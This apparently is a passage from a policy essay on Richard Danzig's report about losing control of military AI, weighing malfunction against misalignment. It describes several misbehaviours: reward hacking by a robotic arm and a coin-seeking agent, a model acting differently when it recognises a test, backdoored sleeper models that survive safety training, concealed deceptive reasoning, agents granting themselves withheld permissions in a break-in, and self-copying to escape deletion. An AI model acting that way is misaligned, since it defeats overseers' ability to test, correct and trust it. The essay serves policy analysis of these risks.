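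CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI alignment for national security officials, uses the Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003 as its examples of ordinary unreliability. It then describes two experiments to show how misalignment differs. In one, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end anyway.

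Unlike the robotic arm, the agent had a correct reward, but nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", so its developers could have tested it a thousand times on the original courses and found no fault. A military would have particular trouble with this, because an enemy will try to create situations that were not in the training.

Danzig's idea of losing control covers malfunction very well. It also includes sabotage and interactions between systems, neither of which requires a fault or a misaligned machine. It partly covers dependence, since he worries about commanders who rely on computers for their information. Misalignment fits his categories least well, as the case of OpenAI's agents showed.

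### Two judgements of the broad meaning

Danzig's broad definition of loss of control is arguably a strength. Experts disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control, but officials can prepare for a faulty targeting system or a runaway computer worm without settling that argument. Such events are also common enough to learn from, whereas a definition limited to irreversible catastrophes leaves officials with no past cases to study.

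Solving alignment would not remove these dangers either. Stix and colleagues argue that what they call pure malfunctions might still happen, because nobody can guarantee in advance that they won't. Interactions between AIs are an even better example. If every AI in two opposing armies did exactly what its own commanders wanted, the armies could still start a war by accident, because the commanders want different things. Safety engineers have long studied how accidents can happen when every part works, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies one of their methods to AI. That method treats an accident as a failure to control a whole system, which is close to Danzig's view.

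The opposing view is that a theory of accidents offers few tools against a machine that works against its operators. Testing is the obvious remedy for malfunctions, but an AI model, unlike a bug, might behave better when it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

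Correction can fail as well. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a trigger, and then to do harm. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Some corrections may make matters worse. A model trained not to mention deception in its written reasoning may learn to hide the intention and keep deceiving.

Several of Danzig's remedies would be weaker against a misaligned AI model. He wants systems that recover quickly, but restarting the model would bring back the same goal. A second copy of the model would not be a useful backup, because it would not fail independently. The model might also read the contingency plans written for it, which a computer worm would not do.

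Using one phrase for so many things also has a drawback. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition, people will raise the alarm over minor incidents until nobody listens. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 shows how this could happen. Its definition of loss of control includes AI that acts contrary to its instructions, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals or subverts a shutdown. Read literally, it could cover both a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief and an AI that copies itself to escape deletion.

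The critics are right that Danzig's categories miss something important, and Bostrom and Amodei's group had already written about it when he was preparing his report. But some precautions work whatever causes the loss of control. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. If the air force's repair planner could only read inspection records, neither a bug nor a misaligned goal could make it falsify them. Restricting permissions is the kind of early design decision Danzig wanted. It becomes less reliable as AI gets more capable, since a system that is good at hacking may give itself permissions its owners withheld, as OpenAI's agents did.

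The agents' break-in also made part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. In February, the report judged that AI could not yet combine the abilities needed for loss of control over long periods in the real world. Five months later, the agents combined several of those abilities in the break-in, though it still did not meet the report's definition of loss of control.

### How people received the report

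Specialists received Danzig's report respectfully. At the Oxford seminar in 2019, he discussed it with Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI, Janina Dill, who works on the ethics and law of war, and Todd Hall, a scholar of international relations. Danzig's biography in the seminar announcement says the Washington Post called his latest paper "brilliant", but speaker biographies usually leave out bad reviews.

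Dafoe is one of the few traceable links between the report and later research. He co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and in 2022 he, Stafford and Trager published the model of two rivals in a race, which cites Danzig. But they cite him on aviation accidents, and their theory owes more to earlier models of races. *The Manhattan Trap* borrows the phrase "technology roulette", and Hendrycks and colleagues quote the line that "superiority is not synonymous with security" when they warn against racing to build superintelligence. They also hold up the example of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Danzig would presumably ask how anyone could show that an AI project met such a standard.

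In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report on managing AI risks. They listed potential loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI and said that keeping models controllable was an unsolved problem. They recommended contingency plans, regular exercises, reviews after incidents, and work with other countries, "including adversaries", on how to respond to AI accidents in real time. Danzig had proposed much of this at CNAS in 2018, but contingency planning is standard advice in many fields, and they could easily have reached it without him.

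The Pentagon, which Danzig most wanted to persuade, has put speed first. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in *Off Target*, it accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Six months earlier, Danzig himself had been urging the department to adopt AI faster.
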